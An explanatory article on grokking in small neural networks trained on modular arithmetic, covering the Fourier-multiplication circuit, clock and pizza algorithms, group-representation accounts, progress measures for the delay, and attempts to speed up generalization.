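# Grokking circuit analyses and attempts to speed up generalization in training

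## What is grokking, and why would anyone want to shorten it?

Grokking is generalization that occurs long after a neural network has fitted its training set. Typically, a small network gets all its training examples right within about a thousand steps, keeps failing on other examples of the same kind for tens of thousands of steps, and then improves to near-perfect accuracy on those too. Power, Burda and colleagues, then at OpenAI, described and named the effect in *Grokking* (2022). Some researchers have since analyzed the internals of such networks to find out what they compute, and others have changed the training procedure so that the networks generalize sooner.

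### Training terms

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs match the known answers for a set of examples, the training set. The experimenter also keeps a held-out set, which papers also call the test or validation set, and never uses its examples to change the weights. A network that does well on the held-out set has generalized, while one that does well only on the training set has memorized it, or overfitted.

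In most grokking experiments the network picks one answer from a fixed list. It produces a raw score for every possible answer, and these scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. The loss is a single number for how wrong the output is, and the usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct answer y:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

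Here z_k is the logit for answer k. With 97 possible answers, a network that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of about 4.6, and a network that is nearly certain of the right answer has a loss close to zero. Accuracy is just the fraction of examples where the right answer has the highest logit. The loss can therefore keep falling after accuracy reaches 100%, and the weights keep changing long after the network has fitted its training set.

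The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, and one application of the rule is a step. The simplest rule multiplies the gradient by a small number, called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. An epoch is a full pass through the training set. Many grokking experiments use the whole training set at every step, so each step is also an epoch.

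AdamW is the standard optimizer for transformers, the networks behind today's language models. It keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by the recent size of that gradient, so weights with small gradients move about as fast as weights with large ones. Separately, it applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Power and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1 in most of their experiments. At those settings, the decay shrinks every weight by 0.1% per step, and a weight with no gradient loses about 63% of its size in a thousand steps.

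### The 2022 observation

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. On a clock, p is 12, so 9 + 5 gives 2. Grokking papers usually set p to a prime such as 97 or 113. With p = 97, there are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible addition problems, few enough to write out as a table.

Power and colleagues trained networks on tables of this kind. Besides addition, they tried subtraction, division and several polynomials modulo 97, as well as the composition of permutations of five objects (the group S5). For each run, they trained the network on a random share of the table's cells and held out the rest for it to fill in. They encoded each number as an unrelated symbol, so the input contained no digits and no indication that 14 comes after 13. The network could fill in the held-out cells correctly only by using regularities among the equations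 in its training set.

The network was a transformer with two layers, four attention heads and about 400,000 weights outside its embedding (the table that turns each symbol into a vector). The best-known run trained on half of the division table modulo 97. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps, but held-out accuracy took nearly a million steps to reach that level. The paper is slightly inconsistent about when held-out accuracy began to rise. According to the text, it rose above chance after 1,000 times as many steps as fitting took. A figure caption reports very little sign of generalization before step 100,000, which is closer to 100 times as many if fitting took almost 1,000 steps.

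Power and colleagues designed that run as an extreme case to show how late generalization can begin. They turned off weight decay and raised the limit on training steps from their usual 100,000 to a million.

They also compared ways of making generalization easier, using the S5 table and up to 100,000 training steps. Weight decay helped most, more than halving the number of training examples the network needed compared with most other interventions. Decaying the weights toward their starting values instead of toward zero also worked, though less well. Adding noise to the gradients or the weights helped somewhat. The learning rate had to be within a fairly narrow range, about one order of magnitude wide.

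The amount of training data also strongly affected how long generalization took. When the training set held between 25% and 30% of the S5 table, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median time to 99% held-out accuracy by 40 to 50%. Compounded over five such cuts, that time grows five- to eightfold. The time needed to fit the training set changed little, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With much larger training sets, the delay mostly disappeared, and training and held-out accuracy rose together. But the network never generalized on the polynomial x³ + xy² + y, even when trained on 95% of its table.

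So the experimenter largely controls the length of the delay. A smaller training set or less weight decay lengthens it, and a claim to have shortened it by a factor of fifty means little without the settings of the baseline run.

Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition and could trace a closed loop through the numbers by repeatedly adding 8. The network had received the numbers as unrelated symbols, but it learned to arrange them somewhat like a clock face. Later researchers identified the procedure behind the loop as Fourier multiplication, which treats numbers as rotations and adds the angles.

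### What a training run looks like

The run that later analyses refer to most often comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs as the training set and AdamW with the same learning rate and weight decay as above. Training accuracy quickly reached 100% while held-out accuracy stayed low, and for thousands of epochs the accuracy plot looks like typical overfitting. After around 10,000 epochs, held-out accuracy rose to nearly 100%. All five repetitions, each from different random starting weights, showed the same pattern.

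In the division run of Power and colleagues, held-out loss changed during the delay before generalization, rising from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and then falling. A network that is wrong on held-out questions can become more confident in its wrong answers, which raises the loss without changing accuracy.

The delay is the number of steps between fitting the training set and reaching high held-out accuracy. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, measured it from the first step with 99% training accuracy to the first step with 99% held-out accuracy. They trained a plain two-layer network without attention on a fifth of the addition table modulo 97. In their illustrative run, the network reached the two thresholds at steps 1,000 and 33,000, a delay of 32,000 steps. Held-out accuracy during the wait was about 19.9%. They describe this as near chance,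 but chance with 97 possible answers is about 1%, so the network had evidently learned part of the pattern well before the jump.

Manir and Rupa repeated the run with other random starting weights. The delays ranged from 20,000 to 210,000 steps, and one of the five networks did not generalize within 400,000 steps. When delays vary this much, a single pair of runs provides almost no evidence about whether a new method is faster.

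### Why two groups cared

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a trained network does by working out the computation in its weights. Researchers look for circuits, parts of the network that each carry out one identifiable computation. This is very hard in large models. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) instead studies a tiny network trained on modular addition, a task with an exact mathematical description. Nanda later described the choice of problem as half accidental and very lucky, because people already wanted an explanation of grokking for other reasons and the network happened to be unusually easy to analyze.

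Much of grokking's appeal to researchers was its suddenness. Language models sometimes gain an ability abruptly as they grow or train longer, and Nanda and colleagues were also thinking of unwelcome abilities, such as exploiting flaws in a reward signal. They wanted a progress measure, a quantity that changes smoothly during training and moves before the visible jump. With grokking, they could reproduce such a jump at will in a network small enough to inspect weight by weight. The table is also finite, so, as *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) notes, an experimenter can test a network on every held-out input instead of estimating its accuracy from a sample.

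For people who train networks for practical use, grokking involves a delay that they might be able to remove. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Grokfast* that few practitioners can wait for generalization if it takes more than ten times as many steps as fitting the training set. Power and colleagues had already found that more computation made up for less data in their experiments, and they suggested checking whether the same is true of other datasets. If it is, a shorter delay would reduce the computation needed to make up for having less data. By 2026 there was a good deal of evidence that the delay can change, and *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) describes it as "a controllable quantity" that depends on the optimizer, the size of the weights and the geometry of the network's internal representations.

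The wait on these toy tasks is trivial in absolute terms. Manir and Rupa ran 400,000 steps in 611 seconds on a laptop's graphics card. Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, needed about 40 seconds with AdamW to reach 95% held-out accuracy on addition modulo 97. The practical case for a faster method rests on the hope that larger and far more expensive training runs contain a similar wait, or that whatever removes the wait also speeds up learning in general. Short runs do, however, let one person test many variants of an optimizer with enough repetitions to tell a real effect from luck. Wang's whole study took 258 runs.

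### How language-model pretraining differs

Pretraining is the first and longest stage in making a large language model. The network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The loss is the same cross-entropy as above, with one logit for each token in a vocabulary of many thousands. The corpus often contains trillions of tokens, and in single-pass pretraining the network trains on most of that text about once. In a grokking experiment, the network instead trains on the same few thousand examples at every step, for thousands of epochs. When most text is new, the loss on each fresh batch is already close to a held-out measurement, and there is no long stretch in which the network has fitted everything and still fails on new examples. Nanda and Lieberum found that on toy tasks, networks trained on ample data in a single epoch generalized without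 any delay. To get grokking on the addition of five-digit numbers, they had to cut the training set to about 700 examples and add weight decay. Some passages in real corpora recur many times, and developers may repeat sources that they value, but the contrast with a fixed table of 9,409 equations is still very large.

### The main works in order

Power, Burda and colleagues presented an early version of the grokking paper at a 2021 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR and released the fuller text in January 2022. Nanda and Lieberum posted their analysis of a modular-addition network that August, and Nanda and colleagues published the expanded circuit analysis in January 2023. Lee and colleagues introduced their gradient filtering method in May 2024.

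Most of the optimizer studies came later. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, January 2025) examined rounding errors in the softmax. *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold, April 2025) compared AdamW with the newer optimizer Muon, and *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* followed in October. Manir and Rupa compared architectures and weight-decay settings in March 2026, and Wang analyzed Muon that July.

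## What algorithm does the trained network use?

A network that has grokked modular addition gives correct answers for thousands of pairs it never trained on, so its weights must hold a general procedure for adding. Nanda and colleagues examined the weights of a transformer trained on addition modulo 113 and found that this procedure is Fourier multiplication. The network represents each input as a rotation, adds the two rotations, and gives the highest logit to the answer whose rotation matches the result.

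### Addition as rotation

The numbers 0 to p − 1 can be spaced evenly around a circle so that adding 1 always moves a number by the same angle. After p such moves the number is back where it started, so adding angles gives addition modulo p. The angle is w = 2πk/p, where the whole number k, called the frequency, is the number of full turns in p moves. With k = 1 the numbers are in counting order around the circle, and with a larger k they are in some other order. Frequencies k and p − k have the same cosine, so an odd p has (p − 1)/2 distinct frequencies, or 56 for p = 113.

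Fourier multiplication starts in the embedding, where the vector for each number a contains cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a handful of frequencies w. For each frequency, these two values are the coordinates of the number's point on the circle.

The network then has to get from two separate angles to their sum. The standard identities are:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

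Each term multiplies something that depends on a by something that depends on b. Weighted sums cannot do that, so the attention heads and the neurons do the multiplication. An attention head carries information from the positions of a and b to the position of the equals sign, where the network produces its answer. How much the head takes from each position also depends on a and b, so the head in effect multiplies one function of the inputs by another. The heads are followed by the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which is made up of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU.

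The readout compares the summed angle with every possible answer c:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

For any c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the output weights can store, so this step needs only a weighted sum. The result reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo p. The logit for c is the sum of these cosines over all the frequencies the network uses.

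### An example with p = 7

For example, if a = 3 and b = 6, their sum is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. At k = 1, adding 1 rotates the angle by a seventh of a turn, so 3 has the coordinates (−0.90, 0.43) and 6 has (0.62, −0.78). The identities give −0.22 for the cosine of the summed angle and 0.97 for its sine, which are the coordinates of 2. The readout is therefore 1 for c = 2 and 0.62 for c = 3.

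Seven numbers allow three distinct frequencies. The table gives the readout for every candidate answer.

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

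One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest logit, so accuracy would already be perfect, but the loss would still be high. With k = 1 alone, softmax gives the right answer a probability of only 31%, because the logits for 1 and 3 are so close to it. All three frequencies together give it 85%. Larger logits explain only part of that gain, since tripling the single wave raises the probability to just 59%. The rest comes from adding waves that all peak at the right answer but cancel elsewhere, which lowers the logits for 1 and 3.

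The problem is much worse at p = 113, where a single wave gives some wrong answers a score of 0.9985, compared with 1 for the right answer. To make the right answer a hundred times as likely as those, the network would have to multiply the wave by about 3,000, and weight decay penalizes weights that large. Adding a second frequency requires much smaller weights. Answers that are off by 8 score 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.990 at k = 35. Answers that are off by 16 score above 0.96 at both frequencies, but a third wave, at k = 52, gives them a clearly negative score.

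### The evidence from one network

Nanda and colleagues mostly analyzed a single trained network, the 113-number transformer from the previous section. It has vectors of length 128, four attention heads and 512 neurons. It has no layer normalization, a rescaling step in most transformers, and this makes its weights easier to read. They offered four lines of evidence.

The first piece of evidence was periodicity. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each one. In the embedding, only six of the 56 frequencies had appreciable strength. The later parts of the network used five of these, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which are the key frequencies. The attention weights and neurons were also periodic. When the researchers transformed the logits over both inputs, only 20 of the 12,769 possible components stood out, and all 20 belonged to the key frequencies.

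Periodicity suggests rotations, but it does not show that the network adds angles. Stronger evidence comes from multiplying the output matrices together, which gives a single matrix that leads from the 512 neurons to the 113 logits. This matrix could have had rank 113, with the logits depending on 113 independent combinations of neurons. Its rank was about 10, with a cosine and a sine direction for each of the five key frequencies. A matrix built from those ten directions differed from the real one by less than 0.55% of its size. If the network adds angles, the neurons' activity along these directions should vary with the inputs as cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) do, and those functions explained between 93% and 98% of the variance. A weighted sum of the five readout cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

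For 433 of the 512 neurons, products and squares of sines and cosines at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activity. These neurons thus fall into groups by frequency. The 44 neurons in the k = 14 group, for instance, affected the logits only through the sine and cosine at that frequency.

The fourth line of evidence was ablation, removing or replacing part of a network and measuring how its performance changes. The unaltered network had a loss of 0.00000024.

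| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) parts of the neurons' activity | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove all frequencies from the logits except the five key ones | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten readout directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten readout directions | 5.27 |

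Removing all but the key frequencies from the logits cut the loss by 70%, while removing any one of the key frequencies raised it substantially. The 70% cut is a tiny absolute reduction, since the network was already almost certain of every answer. The last two rows are stronger evidence, because the network performs just as well with only the ten directions, and without them it does worse than a uniform guess, which has a loss of 4.73. Nanda and colleagues later turned two of these ablations into progress measures, restricted and excluded loss.

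Four more runs from other random starting weights showed the same pattern with different frequencies, three or four per network. The pattern also appeared in two-layer transformers and in networks trained with other training-set sizes or with the moduli 53 and 109, but the fit varied. In a network trained on 80% of the pairs, the readout cosines explained only 64% of the variance in the logits. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, did not have sparse embeddings.

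### What "fully reverse-engineered" covers

In their abstract, Nanda and colleagues say that they "fully reverse engineer the algorithm learned by these networks". For their main network, they give a formula for each stage from embedding to logits, and the network still works when the formulas replace most of its parts. Few analyses of larger networks have produced results nearly as strong.

The algorithm does not account for everything in the weights. The single-frequency formulas fit 79 of the 512 neurons poorly. The analysis also leaves out a connection that bypasses the MLP layer. Removing that connection raised the loss three- to fourfold, but the loss was so small to begin with that accuracy stayed the same.

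The 2023 analysis left a larger gap in explaining the multiplication. Two of the four attention heads formed the required products, one at k = 35 and the other at k = 52. The other two only strengthened the signal at all five key frequencies. The products at 14, 41 and 42 must therefore arise in the MLP layer, where each neuron adds up its inputs and ReLU sets negative totals to zero. The analysis showed that these products are present but not how ReLU produces them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) later offered a partial explanation, based on the groups of inputs that activate a neuron.

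The analysis also does not explain why training settled on the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, or establish whether networks of a different design would learn the same method. Later work investigated both questions.

### Clock and pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a second algorithm in networks trained on addition modulo 59. The paper compares a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention was fixed to weight both inputs equally. Both represented the numbers as points on circles. The standard transformer then added angles as described above, which the paper calls the clock algorithm. The transformer with fixed attention could not use its heads to multiply, and instead worked from the average of the two inputs' points.

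That average is the midpoint between a and b, and it lies inside the circle:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

For all pairs (a, b) with the same sum, the midpoint between E_a and E_b, the points for a and b, lies on one line through the center. To find the sum, the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is nearest to, and the regions around the lines look like slices of a pizza. The midpoint's angle is half of what the readout needs, so the neurons have to double it. They can do this without multiplying the inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value.

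The logits of the two algorithms differ by one factor:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

When a and b are nearly opposite on the circle, their midpoint is close to the center and the factor is close to zero, so this frequency gives very little information about the sum. In the example with p = 7, the numbers 3 and 6 have factors of 0.22, 0.90 and 0.62 at the three frequencies. The total for the right answer falls from 3 to 1.75, and the totals for the wrong answers 5 and 6 rise from −0.5 to 0.22. Using several frequencies therefore helps even more here, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another.

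Zhong and colleagues tested the difference in several ways. If a network uses only the sum of the two embeddings, the same small change to either one has the same effect on the logits. The average similarity of the two effects, which can be at most 1, was 0.99 in the network with fixed attention and 0.33 in the standard transformer. They also kept only one circle of the embedding at a time. Accuracy then dropped to zero at particular values of a − b in the network with fixed attention, as the pizza formula predicts, while in the standard transformer it did not depend on a − b.

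With only one circle left, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits of the network with fixed attention. The clock formula explained 75%, even though that network does not use the clock algorithm. A fairly good fit to the outputs is therefore weak evidence about the mechanism unless someone has also tried a rival formula. Nanda and colleagues had no rival formula to try when they reported their 95% fit.

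To see what determines which method a network learns, Zhong and colleagues mixed learned and fixed attention in varying proportions. Networks mostly used the clock method when the share of learned attention was above a certain threshold, and mostly used the pizza method when it was below. The threshold was higher for wider networks. Some networks fell between the two methods, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that these use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. Something similar may be true of the main network of Nanda and colleagues, where attention multiplied at only two of the five key frequencies, but Zhong and colleagues did not examine that network.

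Many of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% among those with two to four layers. In others, the embedded numbers lay along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues left the noncircular networks for later study. A network counted as circular only if it scored at least 99.5% on a measure of circularity, so some of the excluded networks may have had imperfect circles. Even so, the counts are evidence against the idea that a small transformer trained on modular addition will reliably learn one textbook algorithm.

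### Permutations, matrices and cosets

Modular addition is a simple case of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two and an inverse that undoes each one. The 120 shuffles of five objects form another group, S5, where the order of combination matters. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposes a version of Fourier multiplication that works for every finite group.

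Their version uses a representation, which assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each element g so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two elements. The network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and computes a logit for each candidate c:

$$\operatorname{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right)$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. It is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are two-by-two rotations, and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)). Each key frequency is one representation, and Fourier multiplication is a special case of this algorithm.

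Chughtai and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on S5 and found evidence of two representations. The sign representation is a single number, +1 or −1, depending on whether an even or odd number of swaps produces the shuffle, so it can only narrow the 120 candidates to 60. The standard representation uses four-by-four matrices. Together they explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and keeping only that part of the logits lowered the loss by 70%. The embedding matrices could have had rank 120 but had rank 17, which matches the 16 entries of each standard matrix plus the single sign.

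Networks used the same general scheme across groups and architectures, but how many representations they used, which ones, and the order in which these appeared varied from run to run. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that only the general principles carry over from one network to another.

McCracken and colleagues report that Stander, Yu, Fan and Biderman (2024) reverse-engineered networks trained on permutation groups under identical conditions and found circuits based on cosets. A coset is the set formed by combining every member of a smaller group inside the larger one with one fixed element. Modulo 6, for example, the cosets of {0, 3} are {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. A network can use cosets by checking which one each input belongs to, without multiplying matrices. McCracken and colleagues say the finding refutes the claim that networks generally use matrix multiplication.

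Finding the 16 dimensions of the standard representation in the embedding cannot settle whether the network multiplies matrices or sorts its inputs into cosets, so two careful groups could easily disagree. Whether a shuffle moves object 1 to place 2 is a question about cosets, and S5 has 25 questions of that form, one for each pair of object and place. Coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, with the average subtracted, the answers span exactly the same 16 dimensions.

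### One abstract algorithm

McCracken and colleagues tried to unify these findings. They started from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about remainders. Suppose a number modulo 91, which is 7 × 13, leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the number to a coset, and the only number in both cosets is 10.

A prime such as 113 has no proper cosets to intersect, so they defined approximate ones. At frequency 14 modulo 113, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbors on the circle, because 14 × 8 = 112 is just short of a full 113. An approximate coset is a run of such neighbors. A neuron whose input follows a wave is active around the wave's peaks, and they prove that such a neuron in the first layer is active on an approximate coset that contains the right answer. Neurons with different frequencies are active on different runs, and the readout favors the number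 the runs share. On this account, a ReLU neuron can respond to a + b without multiplying, because it responds strongly only when a and b both fall in suitable runs.

They also proved a bound on how many frequencies a network needs. With n possible answers and m frequencies drawn at random, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm with probability at least ρ if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

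For n = 113 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough in at least half of all draws, and six are enough in at least 90%. Nanda and colleagues found three to five frequencies in their main runs. The required number grows only logarithmically with n. McCracken and colleagues trained networks across a wide range of moduli, and logarithmic curves closely fit the frequency counts.

The experiments covered transformers with fixed and with learned attention, as well as plain networks without attention, each with one to four layers. In many of these networks, replacing first-layer neurons with simple waves, and later neurons with sums of waves, did not reduce accuracy. With the modulus 66, which does have proper cosets, all the architectures tended to use the frequencies that match those cosets.

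Whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm or two depends on the level of description. McCracken and colleagues compare the situation to a search procedure that two programmers implement with different data structures. The distinction still matters for predicting which inputs a network is likely to get wrong, because only the pizza has trouble with particular differences a − b. The proposal for groups in general remains a conjecture. It rests on cyclic and permutation groups, and McCracken and colleagues did not test the many groups between these extremes.

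### How frequencies win out in training

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how each neuron comes to have a single frequency. The researchers trained a plain two-layer network with 512 neurons on addition modulo 23, for most of the study using the full table with nothing held out. At the start, a neuron's weights are random and contain a mixture of all 11 frequencies. By the end, its input weights follow one cosine wave and its output weights another of the same frequency. The output wave's phase, meaning its shift along the number line, is exactly twice the input wave's.

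For a given neuron and frequency, let α be the strength of the input wave, β the strength of the output wave, and D the gap between the output phase and twice the input phase. While the weights are still small, the strengths change over time roughly as follows:

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D$$

Training meanwhile pushes D toward zero. A frequency with well-aligned phases grows faster, and as it grows, both its growth and its alignment speed up. The frequencies within a neuron hardly affect each other during this stage, so the one that starts with the largest strengths and the smallest gap comes to dominate the neuron. He and colleagues call this a lottery-ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates.

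They also worked out how the trained neurons combine. Each neuron's contribution to the logit for c contains the useful term cos(w(a+b−c)) and two other terms that depend on the neuron's own phase. When each frequency has many neurons with phases spread evenly around the circle, the unwanted terms cancel in the sum. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. If every frequency is also present, the total has a peak at the right answer and two false peaks about half as high, at 2a and 2b modulo p. In the example with p = 7, the false peaks are at 6 and 5, the two wrong answers that came closest with the pizza algorithm. They match because this network also adds the two embeddings before any nonlinear step, and its logits contain a squared version of the pizza factor.

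A test by He et al. supports this account. ReLU is half the sum of x and |x|, and with evenly spread phases the x parts cancel. Only the absolute value should then matter, and any other function that treats x and −x alike should do about as well. The test replaced the ReLU in a trained network with other functions, without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x² or x⁴, but fell to about 4% with x or x³, which change sign with their input. That is roughly chance for 23 possible answers.

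The proofs assume simpler conditions than most grokking experiments use: a square activation instead of ReLU, the full table as training data, and very small starting weights. In the lottery, frequencies also compete within each neuron, not across the whole network. All 11 frequencies remained across this network's 512 neurons, whereas the transformer of Nanda and colleagues kept five out of 56. McCracken and colleagues found that a plain one-layer network goes from using all frequencies to using a few when a trainable embedding or more layers are added, but they write that they do not know why.

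## What did the analyses show about the cause of the delay?

Nanda and colleagues found that the network's circuit for Fourier multiplication formed well before held-out accuracy rose. Held-out accuracy does not show whether the circuit grows slowly throughout the delay or appears suddenly at the end, so they measured its growth using what they knew about the finished circuit. Other researchers have tried to explain why the network memorizes first, why it later changes method, and how long the change takes.

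### Restricted and excluded loss

Both progress measures use the Fourier transform of the logits over both inputs. Only 20 of its 12,769 components stood out, all at the five key frequencies.

Let z be the full logits, m their constant part, and K the part in the 20 key components. The two measures are:

$$L_{\text{restricted}} = L(m + K) \qquad L_{\text{excluded}} = L_{\text{train}}(z - K)$$

Restricted loss is the loss the network would have if it computed its outputs using only Fourier multiplication. It falls as the circuit that does this gets stronger, even while other parts of the network interfere with the outputs.

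Excluded loss is the loss on the training set after removing the key components. The logits of a memorized answer depend on the particular pair, so they spread over thousands of components, and removing 20 of them changes little. If the network uses Fourier multiplication to produce its training answers, removing the same 20 components ruins those answers. Excluded loss therefore measures how well the network would still fit the training examples by memorization alone.

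Nanda and colleagues also tracked the sum of the squared weights, as well as the Gini coefficient of the frequency strengths in the embedding and the readout. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, so a high value means that a few frequencies hold most of the strength.

### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

These measures divide the main run into three phases.

| | Memorization (epochs 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
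|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | High | Flat | Drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Gini coefficient | Roughly flat | Rises slowly | Rises sharply |

During memorization, excluded loss falls along with training loss, so the network is fitting its examples without the key frequencies. Training and held-out loss then stay almost flat for 8,000 epochs, so training appears to have stalled if judged by those two curves alone. Meanwhile, excluded loss rises because the network increasingly depends on Fourier multiplication for examples it had already memorized. The squared weights shrink throughout this phase.

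Held-out accuracy stays low because the circuit and the memorized material contribute to the same logits. On a held-out pair, the circuit raises the right answer's logit, but the memorized material can raise the logits of wrong answers by more. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies, accuracy improved earlier than in the full network. The visible jump comes during cleanup, the last stage of a gradual process, when the memorized material disappears, the squared weights fall steeply, and the network starts to answer held-out pairs correctly.

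The four other runs went through the same phases. All five networks finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup happened at different times in each. The differences in delay came almost entirely from what happened after memorization.

### The role of regularization and data

The timing suggests that weight decay drives the process, but only experiments that change the weight decay can test this. Without weight decay, the network did not grok and excluded loss did not rise, so the circuit apparently never began to form. In these networks, weight decay seems to help build the circuit as well as remove the memorized answers.

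Grokking also got faster as weight decay increased. The paper's text gives averages of 3,000 epochs at a weight decay of 0.3 and 20,000 at 3.0, but these figures are probably swapped, since they contradict the sentence they appear in.

Weight decay is a form of regularization, which discourages a network from overfitting. Nanda and colleagues replaced it with two other forms, dropout and an L1 penalty. Networks grokked in all three runs when dropout switched off 20% or 50% of the neurons, but never with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. Nanda and colleagues suggest that Fourier multiplication requires spreading the computation over many neurons, which dropout and weight decay encourage and an L1 penalty discourages. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because AdamW rescaled the L1 penalty along with the gradient but applied weight decay separately.

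"Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability" found that networks do not grok without regularization, but this finding depends on how long the networks were trained. The paper's main runs lasted 40,000 epochs. Power and colleagues trained a network on division without weight decay, and it generalized after nearly a million steps.

The amount of data mattered just as much. Networks trained on 10% or 20% of the addition table did not generalize within 40,000 epochs. Those trained on 30% to 50% generalized after a delay, and with 60% or more, training and held-out loss fell together. With a modulus of 401, 30% of the table was about 48,000 examples, and the networks generalized immediately at every weight decay tried.

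Limiting the data also produced a delay on two tasks besides five-digit addition: continuing a repeated stretch of a random sequence, and picking out the single token above a certain value. The delay appeared on both tasks when training used only 512 examples, but not when it used fresh examples at every step.

### Limits of the progress measures

Nanda and colleagues state several limits of these measures. Computing restricted or excluded loss requires the key frequencies, which differ from run to run and are known only once the circuit has formed. In a footnote, they suggest a partial workaround of computing excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest value. That still requires knowing that the network uses frequencies. Discovering this took a lot of manual work on a very small network, and the result applies to one kind of task. The measures also have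 no known threshold at which the jump occurs, so they show progress but can't be used to predict when the jump will happen.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, tested a signal called the commutator defect, which requires no knowledge of the circuit. Two copies of the network start from the same weights. One takes a training step on batch A and then on batch B, and the other takes them in reverse order. The commutator defect is the distance between the two copies' final weights, divided by the product of the two step lengths. It is zero if a step on one batch leaves the gradient on the other unchanged, and large where the gradient changes quickly as the weights change.

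After studying the defect in modular arithmetic, Xu also studied it in SCAN, where a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and in a task where the network tracks how deeply parentheses are nested. The defect rose before generalization in all 11 SCAN runs where both events could be detected, and in all 15 parenthesis runs that generalized. Only one of the 13 SCAN runs and one of the 16 parenthesis runs failed to generalize, so these counts provide little information about how often the defect rises without generalization following.

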